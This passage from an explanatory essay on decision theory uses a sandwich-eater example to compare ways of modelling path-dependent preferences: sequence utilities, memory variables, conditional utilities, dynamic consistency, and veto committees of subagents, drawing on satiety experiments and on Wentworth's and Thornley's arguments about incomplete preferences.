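to the total, with later periods discounted. M is positive for pleasant memories and can be negative for unpleasant ones. In a simpler version, the value of today's memories depends only on the value of yesterday's memories and on what the person consumed yesterday.

This model can also produce the sandwich reversal, but for a different reason. Her existing memories are the same whichever sandwich she picks, so they can't affect her choice unless she cares about what she will remember later. Suppose u(P) is always 3 and u(J) is always 2, but remembering a change is worth 2 on the following day. If she had peanut butter on Monday, then on Tuesday jam gives her 2 + 2 = 4 and peanut butter only 3. If she had jam on Monday, peanut butter gives her 3 + 2 = 5 and jam only 2. Her preference on Tuesday therefore depends on what she ate on Monday. But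 if Wednesday is the last day of the plan, she will take peanut butter then, whatever she has eaten. Someone who has had enough of peanut butter would still want a change on the last day.

M can make repetition more or less attractive, depending on how past experiences combine. In Minardi and Savochkin's savings problem, people with a large stock of memories consume less because remembering partly substitutes for consuming. In habit models, by contrast, a larger stock usually goes with higher consumption.

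A memory variable needn't have anything to do with enjoyment. Minardi and Savochkin mention a well-known example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and would be equally happy to give it to her son or her daughter. If her son had a treat yesterday, she strictly prefers to give this one to her daughter. The memory variable is which child had the last treat, and giving that child another has lower utility because it's unfair.

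### Whether her tastes have changed

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as fixed and explain changes in behaviour by other things, such as prices, incomes and accumulated experience. On this approach, the sandwich eater's tastes would be the same when she wants jam as when she wanted peanut butter. Stigler and Becker gave the example of someone who listens to more and more music. Her tastes stay the same, but she gets more out of each hour because experience has made her better at appreciating music. Becker and Murphy apply the same idea to addiction and call the accumulated experience "consumption capital".

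On this view, the sandwich eater's taste is the whole function u(next, last), which stays the same from Monday to Tuesday while the last sandwich changes. Someone else could say that her taste itself changes, from peanut butter on Monday to jam on Tuesday. If we know only what she picks for her next meal, we can't decide between these descriptions, because they imply the same choices.

Treating the function as fixed helps when she plans, because she can then compare utilities across different memories. Suppose that having eaten peanut butter made any second meal worth 10 less to her. After peanut butter, she would still prefer jam, at −8, to more peanut butter, at −9. But if both meals counted equally, PJ would fall from 5 to −5 while JP stayed at 5, so she would no longer be indifferent between them when planning and would start with jam. We can't detect this drop in utility from her preferences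 after one particular memory, but we can detect it from her choice of a first meal, provided that she correctly foresees how she will feel.

Stigler and Becker's approach can't be tested if economists can invent a new kind of capital for every change in behaviour, because any reversal can be written as a fixed function of the present option and some feature of the past. It becomes testable only when someone specifies what enters the stock of capital and how that stock changes. Becker and Murphy specify both and derive predictions, such as that addicts respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones. The last-sandwich model is also testable, because it implies that two people with the same tastes who have just eaten jam will choose alike, whatever they ate before that.

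### Evidence from the laboratory

Psychologists have measured something like the drop in utility from repeating a food. In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981), 32 students rated the taste of eight foods from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each then ate as much as they wanted of one randomly assigned food and rated all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, their rating of the food they had eaten had fallen by 0.97 on average, while their ratings of the other foods had fallen by 0.27. The difference was still there after 20 minutes. Roast beef was the one exception, as it remained pleasant even to those who had just filled up on it.

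The eaten food therefore lost 0.70 points relative to the others. That drop would reverse a preference only if the eaten food had started less than 0.70 points ahead. Similarly, the sandwich eater switches to jam only if the penalty for repeating peanut butter is greater than her initial preference for it.

In a second experiment, 24 students ate a first course of either sausages or cheese on crackers, then an unexpected second course. Those given the other food ate 2,937 kilojoules of it on average, while those given the same food again ate 1,394. A general preference for one of the foods can't explain this, because both foods appeared equally often in each condition. The more someone's liking for a food had fallen during the first course, the less of it they tended to eat in the second.

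In another experiment at the same laboratory, 36 female students ate four-course lunches of sandwiches. At one lunch, the filling changed with each course, between egg, tomato, cheese and ham. At another, it stayed the same (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal*). The students ate a third more when the fillings varied (Rolls, Rowe and Rolls, 1982, *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding*). This shows that variety keeps people eating, but it doesn't directly show that their preferences reversed, because nobody chose between two fillings.

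Further experiments suggest that a memory variable should record more than the name of the last food. After eating sausages, the students in the 1981 study also liked chicken less. People ate more when offered yoghurts that differed in flavour, texture and colour, but not when offered cherry, raspberry and strawberry yoghurts with the same texture and appearance. In Rolls, Rowe and Rolls (1982), *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior*, varying the shape of pasta increased intake by 14%. The same paper tested Smarties, sweets whose colours all taste the same. Pleasantness ratings fell by 45 points on a 100-point scale for the colour people had been eating and by 33 points for the other colours, but offering several colours didn't make people eat more.

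Strong favourites also limit the effect, as the last-sandwich model implies. The same researchers offered people cream cheese sandwiches flavoured with salt, curry, or lemon with saccharin. On average, people ate 15% more when they had the three flavours in succession than when they had only their favourite. Embling and colleagues report that the increase occurred only among people who had initially rated the flavours within 35 points of each other.

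Embling and colleagues combined 39 comparisons from 30 studies of variety and food intake. On average, variety increased intake by 0.41 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.55), a small to medium effect. But results varied widely between studies, differences in the foods or participants didn't explain the variation, and the risk of bias was high. In one of the experiments they reviewed, published by Spiegel in 1990, 27 women ate bite-sized sandwiches in three courses. Changing the filling between courses didn't significantly increase the total they ate, but offering all three fillings in every course did. The review left out studies that measured only which foods people chose, so it doesn't show how often preferences reverse.

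Early experiments on brand loyalty, which Puig reviews, give some evidence about choices. Participants chose repeatedly among unfamiliar products. At first they tried everything, as people would if they were learning what they liked, but later they alternated among a few favourites. The later switching is more like the sandwich eater's, since the participants already knew the products by then.

People also seem to anticipate the effect of variety. *Effects of meal variety on expected satiation* reports that people choosing their portions before eating took more of a second course if it differed from the first. A planner needs this kind of foresight to save peanut butter for the meal that counts double.

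It is less clear how long the memory lasts. In an interview with Hetherington (2020), in *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*, Rolls says the effect is greatest two minutes after eating. That timing fits a choice about a second sandwich at the same lunch, but the sandwich eater who plans Monday's and Tuesday's lunches needs a memory that lasts a day. A 2006 experiment by Raynor, included in Embling and colleagues' review, tested a longer gap with 29 male students. Some ate crumb cake every day, while others had different snacks in between. On the fourth day, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much crumb cake they ate. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that yesterday's sandwich makes today's less appealing the way the first half of a meal affects the second.

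## Third answer: use a different utility function after each history

On the third view, eating a sandwich changes the woman's taste, so she needs one utility function for after peanut butter and another for after jam. (Stigler and Becker would instead keep her taste fixed and let her past experience vary.) Each is a conditional utility, which ranks only what she might eat next:

| What she has eaten | Utility of P next | Utility of J next | She takes |
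|---|---|---|---|
| P | vP(P) = 0 | vP(J) = 1 | J |
| J | vJ(P) = 1 | vJ(J) = 0 | P |

The inequalities vP(J) > vP(P) and vJ(P) > vJ(J) are consistent because vP and vJ are different functions. This answer also assumes very little, since we can write down both functions from her two choices at the table without asking how she ranks whole sequences.

### Two functions, two scales

The 1s in the two functions don't mean that jam after peanut butter is as good as peanut butter after jam. Only the order within each function matters, so we could change the values of vJ from 1 and 0 to 110 and 100 and still describe the same preferences. Peanut butter after jam would then have 110 times the value of jam after peanut butter, but that ratio would be just as meaningless. Adding gambles doesn't solve this, because expected utility still lets us choose each function's zero and unit separately, so we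 can't even say whether she wants a change more after jam or after peanut butter.

Haskell distinguishes two kinds of preference. A conditional preference ranks the plans open to someone with one particular history. A grand preference ranks pairs of a history and a plan, so it can compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. You can get every conditional preference from a grand preference by holding the history fixed. It is harder to get a grand preference from conditional ones, because they could be unrelated to one another. For example, the sandwich eater's two functions don't determine whether she ranks PJ above or below JP.

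If she can compare outcomes across histories, those comparisons can show how to convert between the scales. *Partition Dependent Expected Utility* (Scholz and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) studies people who sort gambles into groups and apply a different utility function to each group. Suppose the sandwich eater finds PJ exactly as good as JP, and PP exactly as good as a gamble with a 2/3 chance of JP and a 1/3 chance of JJ. That gamble is worth 2/3 on the vJ scale. Moving from PP to PJ raises vP by 1, and the equally good move from the gamble to JP raises vJ by 1/3, so one unit of vP is worth a third of a unit of vJ. The sequence utility with PJ = JP = 5, PP = 4 and JJ = 2 has the same proportions, because switching sandwiches adds 1 after peanut butter and 3 after jam.

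Scholz and Troccoli Moretti need an axiom to keep such a rate constant. In this example, it requires a coin flip between PJ and PP to be exactly as good as a coin flip between JP and the gamble. They also need the groups to overlap in value. If she preferred every sequence that starts with peanut butter to every sequence that starts with jam, she would never be indifferent between one of each, and the exchange rate would be undetermined.

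### When the functions fit together

Suppose she also ranks the four sequences in advance. Her conditional utilities fit into a single sequence utility if, after each history, they agree with her advance ranking of the sequences that share that history. She must therefore have ranked PJ above PP and JP above JJ. If she did, her advance utility U also represents her later choices, because we can set vP(y) = U(Py) and vJ(y) = U(Jy). If she instead ranked PP above PJ, no single U can represent both her plan and her later choice, because representing her plan requires U(PP) > U(PJ) and representing her choice after peanut butter requires U(PJ) > U(PP).

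This agreement between plans and later choices is called dynamic consistency. Haskell's axiom for it also covers plans that depend on chance events. Under this axiom, if a person will find one continuation at least as good as another whatever happens next, she must rank it at least as high beforehand. This is slightly weaker than the condition above. Someone who is indifferent between PP and PJ in advance but strictly prefers jam when the time comes satisfies Haskell's axiom, although no single U represents both attitudes.

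Path-dependent preferences don't have to violate dynamic consistency. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether people who are free to reconsider a plan will stick to it when everything turns out as they expected. In Strotz's model, a person weights the utility of each moment by how far away it is and adds up the results. These weights shift as time passes, so the person generally abandons the plan unless they discount the future at a constant rate. For someone who does, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957.

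Strotz shows that this result holds even if the utility of a moment depends on past consumption in a complicated way. The planner in the previous section, who eats jam first to save peanut butter for the more important meal, therefore has no reason to change her plan halfway through. She might abandon it if she values the remaining sequences differently when she eats than she did when she planned.

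### The packed lunch

One morning at breakfast, she values the sequences as PP = 4, JP = 3, PJ = 2 and JJ = 1. She would most like two peanut butter sandwiches that day. But if she eats one, she will want jam next, and a colleague is always willing to swap a sandwich for one of the other kind. Her breakfast ranking agrees with her later taste after jam, but not with her later taste after peanut butter. What she ends up eating depends on how she deals with this:

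| Type of chooser | What she does | What she eats | Value at breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Packs two peanut butter sandwiches and swaps the second | PJ | 2 |
| Sophisticated | Expects to want a change, so starts with jam | JP | 3 |
| Resolute | Packs two peanut butter sandwiches and refuses to swap | PP | 4 |

The naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best now, without realizing that she will later revise it. In Strotz's account of saving, such a person is a "spendthrift", who keeps planning to start saving next month.

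The sophisticated chooser knows that she would swap the second peanut butter sandwich, so she ignores PP and compares only PJ and JP. Strotz calls this "consistent planning", or looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond examined both kinds of chooser using the example of a potential addict. She would most like to try a drug and then stop, and would rather abstain than become addicted, but once she has tried it she will prefer to keep taking it. The naive chooser tries the drug and becomes addicted, which she initially considered the worst outcome, while the sophisticated one abstains.

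With only a few sandwiches, you can easily find the sophisticated plan by working backwards from the last meal, but this method doesn't always extend to harder problems. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) show that Strotz's account may not be well defined when there are infinitely many options, and propose an approximation for those cases.

Strotz also describes people who restrict their own future choices. At breakfast, she could ask her colleague to refuse any swap. She would then eat PP, which is worth 1 more to her than JP, so the request is worthwhile if making it lowers her utility by less than 1. Strotz chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. He thinks people would make more such commitments if they were certain about their future tastes and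 opportunities.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the resolute chooser, who carries out her plan because she decided on it. She gets the outcome she ranks highest at breakfast without paying anyone to enforce the plan. However, it isn't clear why she should eat peanut butter at lunch if she prefers jam by then. One reply is that her decision at breakfast is also part of her history and may change what she wants. But if it makes her want the second peanut butter sandwich, she is no longer resisting a preference for jam.

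The table also favours the resolute chooser because it uses her values at breakfast. Judged by her taste after the first sandwich, she does worse than the naive chooser, who gets the jam. Without a common scale, we can't say whether the gain by one standard outweighs the loss by the other. Strotz likens a person over time to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest controls the estate and then dies, leaving the next in charge. To judge how they should divide the estate, we have to compare the brothers' interests.

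Sometimes what she eats doesn't reveal the conflict between her breakfast ranking and her later taste. Suppose that at breakfast she ranks JP first, then PP, PJ and JJ. She ranks PP above PJ, although after peanut butter she would prefer jam. But she plans to start with jam, and after jam she wants peanut butter as planned, so the naive and sophisticated choosers both eat JP. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls preferences "effectively consistent" when people don't revise the plans based on them.

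### Choosing three snacks at once

Experiments have found that people's plans differ from their later choices, but mostly in the opposite direction from the packed lunch example. In a 1990 experiment by Itamar Simonson, people chose snacks for three days. Among those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose one each day.

In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) repeated this with 378 students in 16 weekly classes, who could pick from six snacks, including Snickers bars, tortilla chips and peanuts. Some chose snacks for all three weeks during the first class. Others chose one snack each week without knowing they would choose again. Of the 56 students who chose all at once in the standard version, 25 (45%) picked three different snacks, compared with only 3 of the 41 who chose week by week.

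The 45% alone doesn't prove that they wanted variety, because three random picks from six snacks would all be different 56% of the time. The large gap between the groups is better evidence, since random picking would affect both equally. Read and Loewenstein also asked students who had chosen in advance if they would now prefer a different snack, although they couldn't change it. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of those 37 moved towards less variety, whereas random changes would more often have increased it.

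Read and Loewenstein tested several innocent explanations. Students might have chosen a mixture because they weren't sure what they liked, but giving them samples before they chose didn't reduce variety. They might also have chosen a mixture to learn about the snacks, but promising them samples immediately after they chose didn't reduce variety either. Those who chose week by week might have forgotten their earlier choices, but reminding them didn't increase variety.

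Read and Loewenstein propose two other causes. The first is that people imagine the three occasions as closer together than they are, and so expect to be more tired of their favourite. Among students who picked one snack twice and another once, 65% of those choosing in advance put the snack they picked once in the middle, compared with 28% of those choosing week by week. That order makes sense for someone who expects to need a break from the favourite. In another experiment, with imaginary snacks, 43% of students chose three different snacks for three consecutive weeks, compared with 26% of those who had first chosen for three consecutive days. Choosing for days first presumably made them notice how long a week is. A version with real snacks found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

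Their other explanation is that people treat choices they make together as a package and want variety within it. They tested this on 38 trick-or-treaters at Halloween in 1993. All 13 children who took two chocolate bars at one house chose two different kinds. Of the 25 who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, 12 chose different kinds, about what coin flips would produce. The houses were less than a minute apart and the children had eaten neither bar, so being tired of the taste can't explain the difference. But the groups were small, and the experimenters assigned children by the direction they were walking, not at random.

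The students in effect planned PJ and then, after P, wanted P again. The packed-lunch eater plans PP and then, after P, wants J. Both are dynamically inconsistent, but only the packed-lunch eater wants to switch after P, which is the preference that defines the sandwich example. The students' snacks were also a week apart, far longer than the few minutes over which the food experiments found the strongest drop in liking.

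Later work supports the finding to some extent. In *Which Is Better* (2001), participants most liked low-variety sets of audio tracks, but were more likely to choose high-variety sets when they picked all the tracks at once. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* warns about a related comparison, between building a bundle one item at a time and choosing a ready-made one. With two kinds of sandwich, two of the four possible sequences are mixed, but only one of the three possible packed pairs is. This difference can't explain the snack experiment's results, because students in both groups assigned a snack to each week.

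There is more doubt about partition dependence, a related effect in which people spread their choices evenly across whatever categories they're given. Researchers who retested it by having people take sweets from bowls didn't reliably find it. PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) approved a plan to repeat three other experiments on the effect with a large online sample. The plan doesn't include the snack experiment.

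### Wrong forecasts and the freedom to change one's mind

If the students misjudged what they would want, their plans and later choices may share the same underlying goal. Stuart Armstrong raises this problem in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*. Someone who wants apples today may wrongly expect to want apples tomorrow, when she will want oranges. Asking her today what she wants for tomorrow would give the wrong answer. Armstrong takes this as a strong practical argument for assessing people's preferences over time instead of at a single moment.

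People do make such mistakes. Read and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell in which people ate yoghurt on seven consecutive days. On the first day, they predicted that they would like it much less by the end, but they liked it more on the seventh day than on the first.

To find out whether the woman with the packed lunch made a mistake, we could tell her at breakfast that she will want jam after the first sandwich. If she then packs one of each, her original forecast was wrong. If she still packs two peanut butter sandwiches, her breakfast ranking conflicts with her later taste.

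She might also want, even at breakfast, to be free to follow her taste at lunch. Armstrong gives the wish to follow one's different tastes at different times as an example of a preference about one's own preferences. A commenter on his post thinks the wish to follow one's whims is very common and strong, but also expects to find real inconsistency in wishes of this kind. Here, such a wish could remove the conflict. Suppose a sequence gains 3 in her breakfast values if its second sandwich is the one she wants at lunch. PJ rises from 2 to 5 and JP from 3 to 6, while PP stays at 4 and JJ at 1. She now ranks PJ above PP and JP above JJ, so her breakfast ranking agrees with her later tastes. Any bonus greater than 2 would have this effect. Her wish to follow her tastes can therefore make the two conditional utilities fit into one sequence utility, even if the tastes themselves stay the same.

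### When a choice changes what someone values

The sandwich eater's taste changes briefly and predictably, and she has had both tastes many times. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers decisions for which none of this is true. One problem she raises is that people can't evaluate some experiences until they have had them. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, gives the example of someone who has never eaten Vegemite and so doesn't know how much utility it would have for her. He suggests that this person treat her ignorance as uncertainty about which utility function she has, assign probabilities to the possible functions using evidence such as other people's reports, and calculate expected utility as usual.

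Paul objects that if someone deciding whether to become a parent relies on other people's reports, the decision is less authentically her own. Pettigrew replies that she is using the reports to learn about herself. If 70% of the people in a survey value being a parent highly, she might put the chance that she will too at 70%. But she would abandon that figure if she learned that all their other values differed drastically from hers.

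Paul's other problem is closer to the sandwich case. Pettigrew imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child. She now values time with friends more than time with family, so she prefers not to adopt. If she adopts, her values will reverse and she will be glad she adopted, but if she doesn't, her values will stay the same and she will be glad she didn't. She can know what her utility function will be after each choice and still not know which function to use when choosing.

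Pettigrew's formal solution takes a weighted sum of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to an outcome. Suppose that her present self assigns 4 to adopting and 6 to not adopting, and that as a parent she would assign 8 to adopting. If her present self has weight w and her future self has weight 1 − w, adopting is worth 4w + 8(1 − w), while not adopting is worth 6. She should adopt if w is less than ½.

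The sum works only if both selves' utilities are on a common scale. Halving all the parent's utilities would leave the parent's preferences unchanged, but adopting would then be worth 4 whatever the weights, so she should never adopt. The sandwich eater has the same problem with vP and vJ, though much less is at stake there.

Pettigrew leaves the choice of weights open. If a left-wing voter gave more weight to selves who resemble her present self, she could largely ignore the views of the right-winger she may become. But the same weighting would count against adopting a child merely because she would value different things as a parent. She could ask which values she wants to have, though Pettigrew points out that becoming a parent would probably change that answer too.

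In a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew suggests the answer depends on what kind of thing she values. If she loves Disney water parks now but won't in 20 years, she shouldn't pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for one. If she supports a liberal immigration policy but expects to become illiberal, and she can decide now what the policy will be in 20 years, she should choose a liberal one. His formula therefore counts enjoyment according to her taste at the time of the experience, and moral judgements according to what she believes when she chooses. Friendships and careers fall in between, because people care about having them in their lives even when they aren't enjoying them. The formula adds up how much she values these at every moment from now on.

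If the woman packing her lunch cares only about taste, the formula favours the taste she will have at lunch, so she should pack jam to follow the peanut butter. If she instead avoids jam because of how the factory treats its workers, and expects to stop caring about them after her first sandwich, she should plan at breakfast to eat peanut butter twice. By the same formula, she should follow her new judgement at lunch and accept the swap, so at breakfast she has a reason to ask her colleague to refuse it.

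## Fourth answer: replace the single utility function with a committee

The fourth answer represents one person as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Wentworth proposes this in *Why Subagents?*, calls the members "subagents", and recommends committees for path-dependent preferences in particular. But a veto committee can represent the sandwich eater's preferences only if the state includes what she has already eaten, and then one utility function is usually enough.

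### The pizza agent

Wentworth's agent chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either one alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

Wentworth treats this as an incomplete preference rather than indifference, since an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. We could still number the pizzas, with cheese at 0, pepperoni at 1, mushroom at 2 and both at 3. These numbers agree with every preference the agent has, so Wentworth calls them a "weak" utility function. But a numbering with pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1 would agree just as well. Either numbering ranks one of the two above the other, while the agent prefers neither and keeps whichever it already has.

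A committee of two describes the agent better. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee approves a change if it doesn't lower any member's utility. It approves switching from cheese to pepperoni because this raises the pepperoni member's utility and doesn't lower the mushroom member's. Switching from pepperoni to mushroom would lower the pepperoni member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes it, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse switch.

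### How many members it takes

A veto committee can represent any ranking of finitely many options, as long as the ranking contains no cycles. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it.
2. For each unranked pair x and y, write two complete lists of the options, from worst to best. Both must respect all the arrows, but one puts x above y and the other puts y above x.
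3. Turn each list into a member, whose utility for an option is the option's place in the list.

All members approve the changes the agent wants, because their lists are consistent with the arrows. For each unranked pair, one member vetoes the swap in one direction and another vetoes it in the other. The four pizzas have only one unranked pair, so this method produces a committee of two.

With more unranked pairs, the method can produce more members than necessary. The smallest number that works is called the order dimension of the ranking, because the members' utilities can be treated as coordinates. Cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both at (1, 1), and the agent accepts a move only if it goes neither left nor down. One dimension wouldn't be enough, because a single member who vetoed the swap from pepperoni to mushroom would accept the reverse, and the agent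 refuses both.

Adding anchovies as a third topping raises the dimension to three, if the agent accepts only changes that add toppings without removing any. Some member must veto the swap from pepperoni alone to mushroom with anchovy, and some member must veto the swap from mushroom alone to pepperoni with anchovy. One member can't do both. It would have to rank pepperoni above mushroom with anchovy, and mushroom above pepperoni with anchovy. Since adding a topping never lowers a member's ranking, it would then rank pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above pepperoni, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to any two of the toppings, so the committee needs a different member for each. If there are infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many members.

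Wentworth's argument doesn't cover gambles. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a similar result for gambles by dropping completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The person then has a set of utility functions, and considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

### Why a veto can't produce the reversal

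The pizza agent refuses to swap in either direction, while the sandwich eater wants to change in both. No veto committee over {P, J} can represent her, however many members it has:

- After P she strictly prefers J, so at least one member must have a higher utility for J than for P.
- After J she prefers P, so the committee must approve the change from J to P. But the member who gained from the change to J would lose from the change back, and vetoes it.

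If no member gained from either change, they would all be indifferent, and so would she. Like a single utility function on {P, J}, the committee fails because what she has eaten doesn't affect anyone's utilities.

The same kind of committee does fit the creature of habit, who always wants the same sandwich again. If one member prefers peanut butter and the other prefers jam, then whichever sandwich the person had last, one member will veto a switch to the other.

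These two members would behave like the sandwich eater under a different voting rule, one that lets any single member force a change. After peanut butter, the member who prefers jam forces a change to jam, and after jam, the other member forces a change back. One commenter on *Why Subagents?* thought that the model's results came entirely from the unanimity rule, and Wentworth agreed that they mostly did. The commenter also suspected that committees free to use any rule could represent practically any pattern of preferences, in which case calling someone a committee would tell us little about what they prefer.

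### Adding the history

Wentworth handles path dependence by splitting states. In his example, a traveller's preference between New York and Boston depends on the route he took. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so Wentworth concludes that he can't have a preference between them.

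Wentworth's main example is financial markets. He argues that a market has no utility function because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which prices don't reveal. The traders will never all agree to redistribute it, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. His claim about markets is plausible, but a commenter who searched the economics literature with a colleague found no general proof of it.

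For the sandwich eater, splitting the states turns P and J into PP, PJ, JP and JJ. Her choices at the table give two arrows, from PP to PJ and from JJ to JP, and leave every other pair unranked. Two members can represent this:

| Sequence | Member who favours starting with P | Member who favours starting with J |
|---|---|---|
| PJ | 4 | 2 |
| PP | 3 | 1 |
| JP | 2 | 4 |
| JJ | 1 | 3 |

Both members approve the two changes she wants. They disagree whenever one sequence starts with peanut butter and the other with jam, so one of them vetoes any swap between such sequences.

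These vetoes never matter at the table, though, because she can't exchange a sandwich she has already eaten. Either member alone would make all her choices correctly. If she ranks all four sequences, a single utility function over sequences is enough, as in the first answer.

The committee is useful only if she compares plans in advance and can't rank some of them. Suppose that on Sunday she sticks with whichever of PJ and JP she has already planned, even if someone offers her a penny to switch. A committee whose members can each veto a switch can represent this reluctance, but a single utility function can't. Her reversal doesn't require a committee, because a single utility function can explain it if the state includes the first sandwich.

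### An agent that tires of every topping

Another commenter asked about an agent that starts with no preference between toppings but, once it has a topping, prefers any it hasn't tried. After mushroom it wants pepperoni, and once it has pepperoni, it doesn't want the mushroom back. The commenter wondered whether a committee could represent these preferences without an unreasonable number of members.

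Wentworth replied that his method works, and estimated that n toppings require about n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. The agent can currently have any of the n toppings, and it may or may not have tried each of the other n − 1. That makes 4 states for two toppings, 12 for three and 5,120 for ten. He didn't know offhand how many committee members would be needed.

With two toppings, the agent wants to switch from the first to the second only if it hasn't tried the second, and from the second to the first only if it hasn't tried the first. These two moves are separate arrows, like the sandwich eater's, so two members are enough. If we only need to predict what the agent chooses, a single utility function equal to the number of toppings tried so far is enough, however many toppings there are. Trying a new topping raises it by 1, and going back to an old one leaves it unchanged.

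Wentworth thought it would be better to model this agent as uncertain, since its memory consists of what it has learned about each topping. That wouldn't help with the sandwich eater, who already knows what both peanut butter and jam taste like and still goes back to peanut butter after jam.

### The case for giving up vetoes

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and his co-author David argue that the members of a veto committee can usually do better by bargaining away some of their vetoes, and that this turns the committee into a single utility maximizer. Their example is a pizza that the two of them have to share:

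| Pizza | John Wentworth's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Both committee members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so the committee leaves anchovy unranked against both. Treating "unranked" as "equally good" doesn't work here, because anchovy would then equal both mushroom and pepperoni, even though pepperoni is better than mushroom. The essay calls such preferences strongly incomplete.

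The preferences over the four pizzas in *Why Subagents?* are not strongly incomplete. Pepperoni and mushroom are the only unranked pair, so we can give cheese a utility of 0, pepperoni and mushroom 1 each, and the pizza with both toppings 2. An agent that swaps only for a gain will then not trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. It would need a committee only if it also refused to trade, say, a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza plus a penny.

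To see why John and David would bargain, suppose they start with cheese and two series of offers are equally likely. In one, someone offers them mushroom and then anchovy, and in the other, anchovy and then pepperoni. They accept the first offer in both cases, but John vetoes the change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the change from anchovy to pepperoni. They end up with mushroom or anchovy.

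If they sign a contract beforehand to give up these two vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni instead. John's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5. The chance of anchovy is still one half, so the contract in effect replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

This contract would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25 if the offers of anchovy and then pepperoni were three times as likely as the others. The essay's solution is to randomize, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only 1/3. The chance of anchovy then stays at 3/4, the remaining 1/4 chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni, and both parties gain 0.25 in expected utility.

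Wentworth and David conclude that such an improvement always exists when preferences are strongly incomplete. Once the members have made every deal that benefits them, any options that are still unranked can be assigned the same utility, and one function represents the whole committee. A commenter objected that a randomized contract may leave the preferences incomplete, as it does here whenever David keeps his veto. Wentworth answered that the argument requires only that some improvement exists, not that a single contract removes all the incompleteness.

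The sandwich eater's two-member committee is also strongly incomplete, since it prefers PJ to PP and ranks neither against JP. But at the table nobody can offer her JP in place of PJ, so the members have nothing to bargain over. Another commenter raised a version of this problem in which reaching the better outcome would require John to die and come back to life. Wentworth accepted that the argument weakens when a trade has no chance of happening. The members could still agree on how to rank the two pizzas or sequences, but that wouldn't change what they got. The case for bargaining does apply to the sandwich eater on Sunday, when she can still swap one plan for another.

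### Objections to the contracts argument

The essay admits it is odd that the committee's members ignore the future when they vote on each swap but look ahead when they sign contracts. This makes sense if a designer or evolution shapes the members' preferences in advance. Otherwise, they should value each pizza partly for what they could later exchange it for. John and David might also disagree about which offers are likely, in which case they might not find probabilities that suit them both.

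Elliott Thornley had prompted the essay by proposing incomplete preferences as a way to make AI systems that people can shut down. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he objects that contracts are unnecessary if the agent looks ahead. He suggests the "Caprice Rule", under which the agent rejects a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on all of its utility functions and better on at least one, and can choose arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose John and David have mushroom, and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Under this rule they won't keep the mushroom, since both prefer pepperoni, but they still have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

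Wentworth replied that agents usually don't know in advance which trades will be available. Thornley answered that an agent can assign probabilities to future offers and apply the rule to the resulting gambles. If the agent doesn't foresee an offer, missing out on it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences. Thornley seems right that an agent can look ahead without completing its preferences, although someone designing a short-sighted agent might still have reason to complete that agent's preferences.

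Another commenter doubted that the members would always reach a deal, because contracts can be expensive and people with private information sometimes fail to make trades that would benefit them both. This is a serious problem for a market, but it matters less for the sandwich eater unless the members of her committee can hide information from one another.

### Status quo bias

Economists have long studied people who behave like the pizza agent. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) found that people disproportionately stick with what they have, both in experiments and when university staff choose health plans and retirement programmes. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, almost half of the participants who could choose between two goods took the first. Of the participants who were given that good and allowed to exchange it for the other, about 90% kept it.

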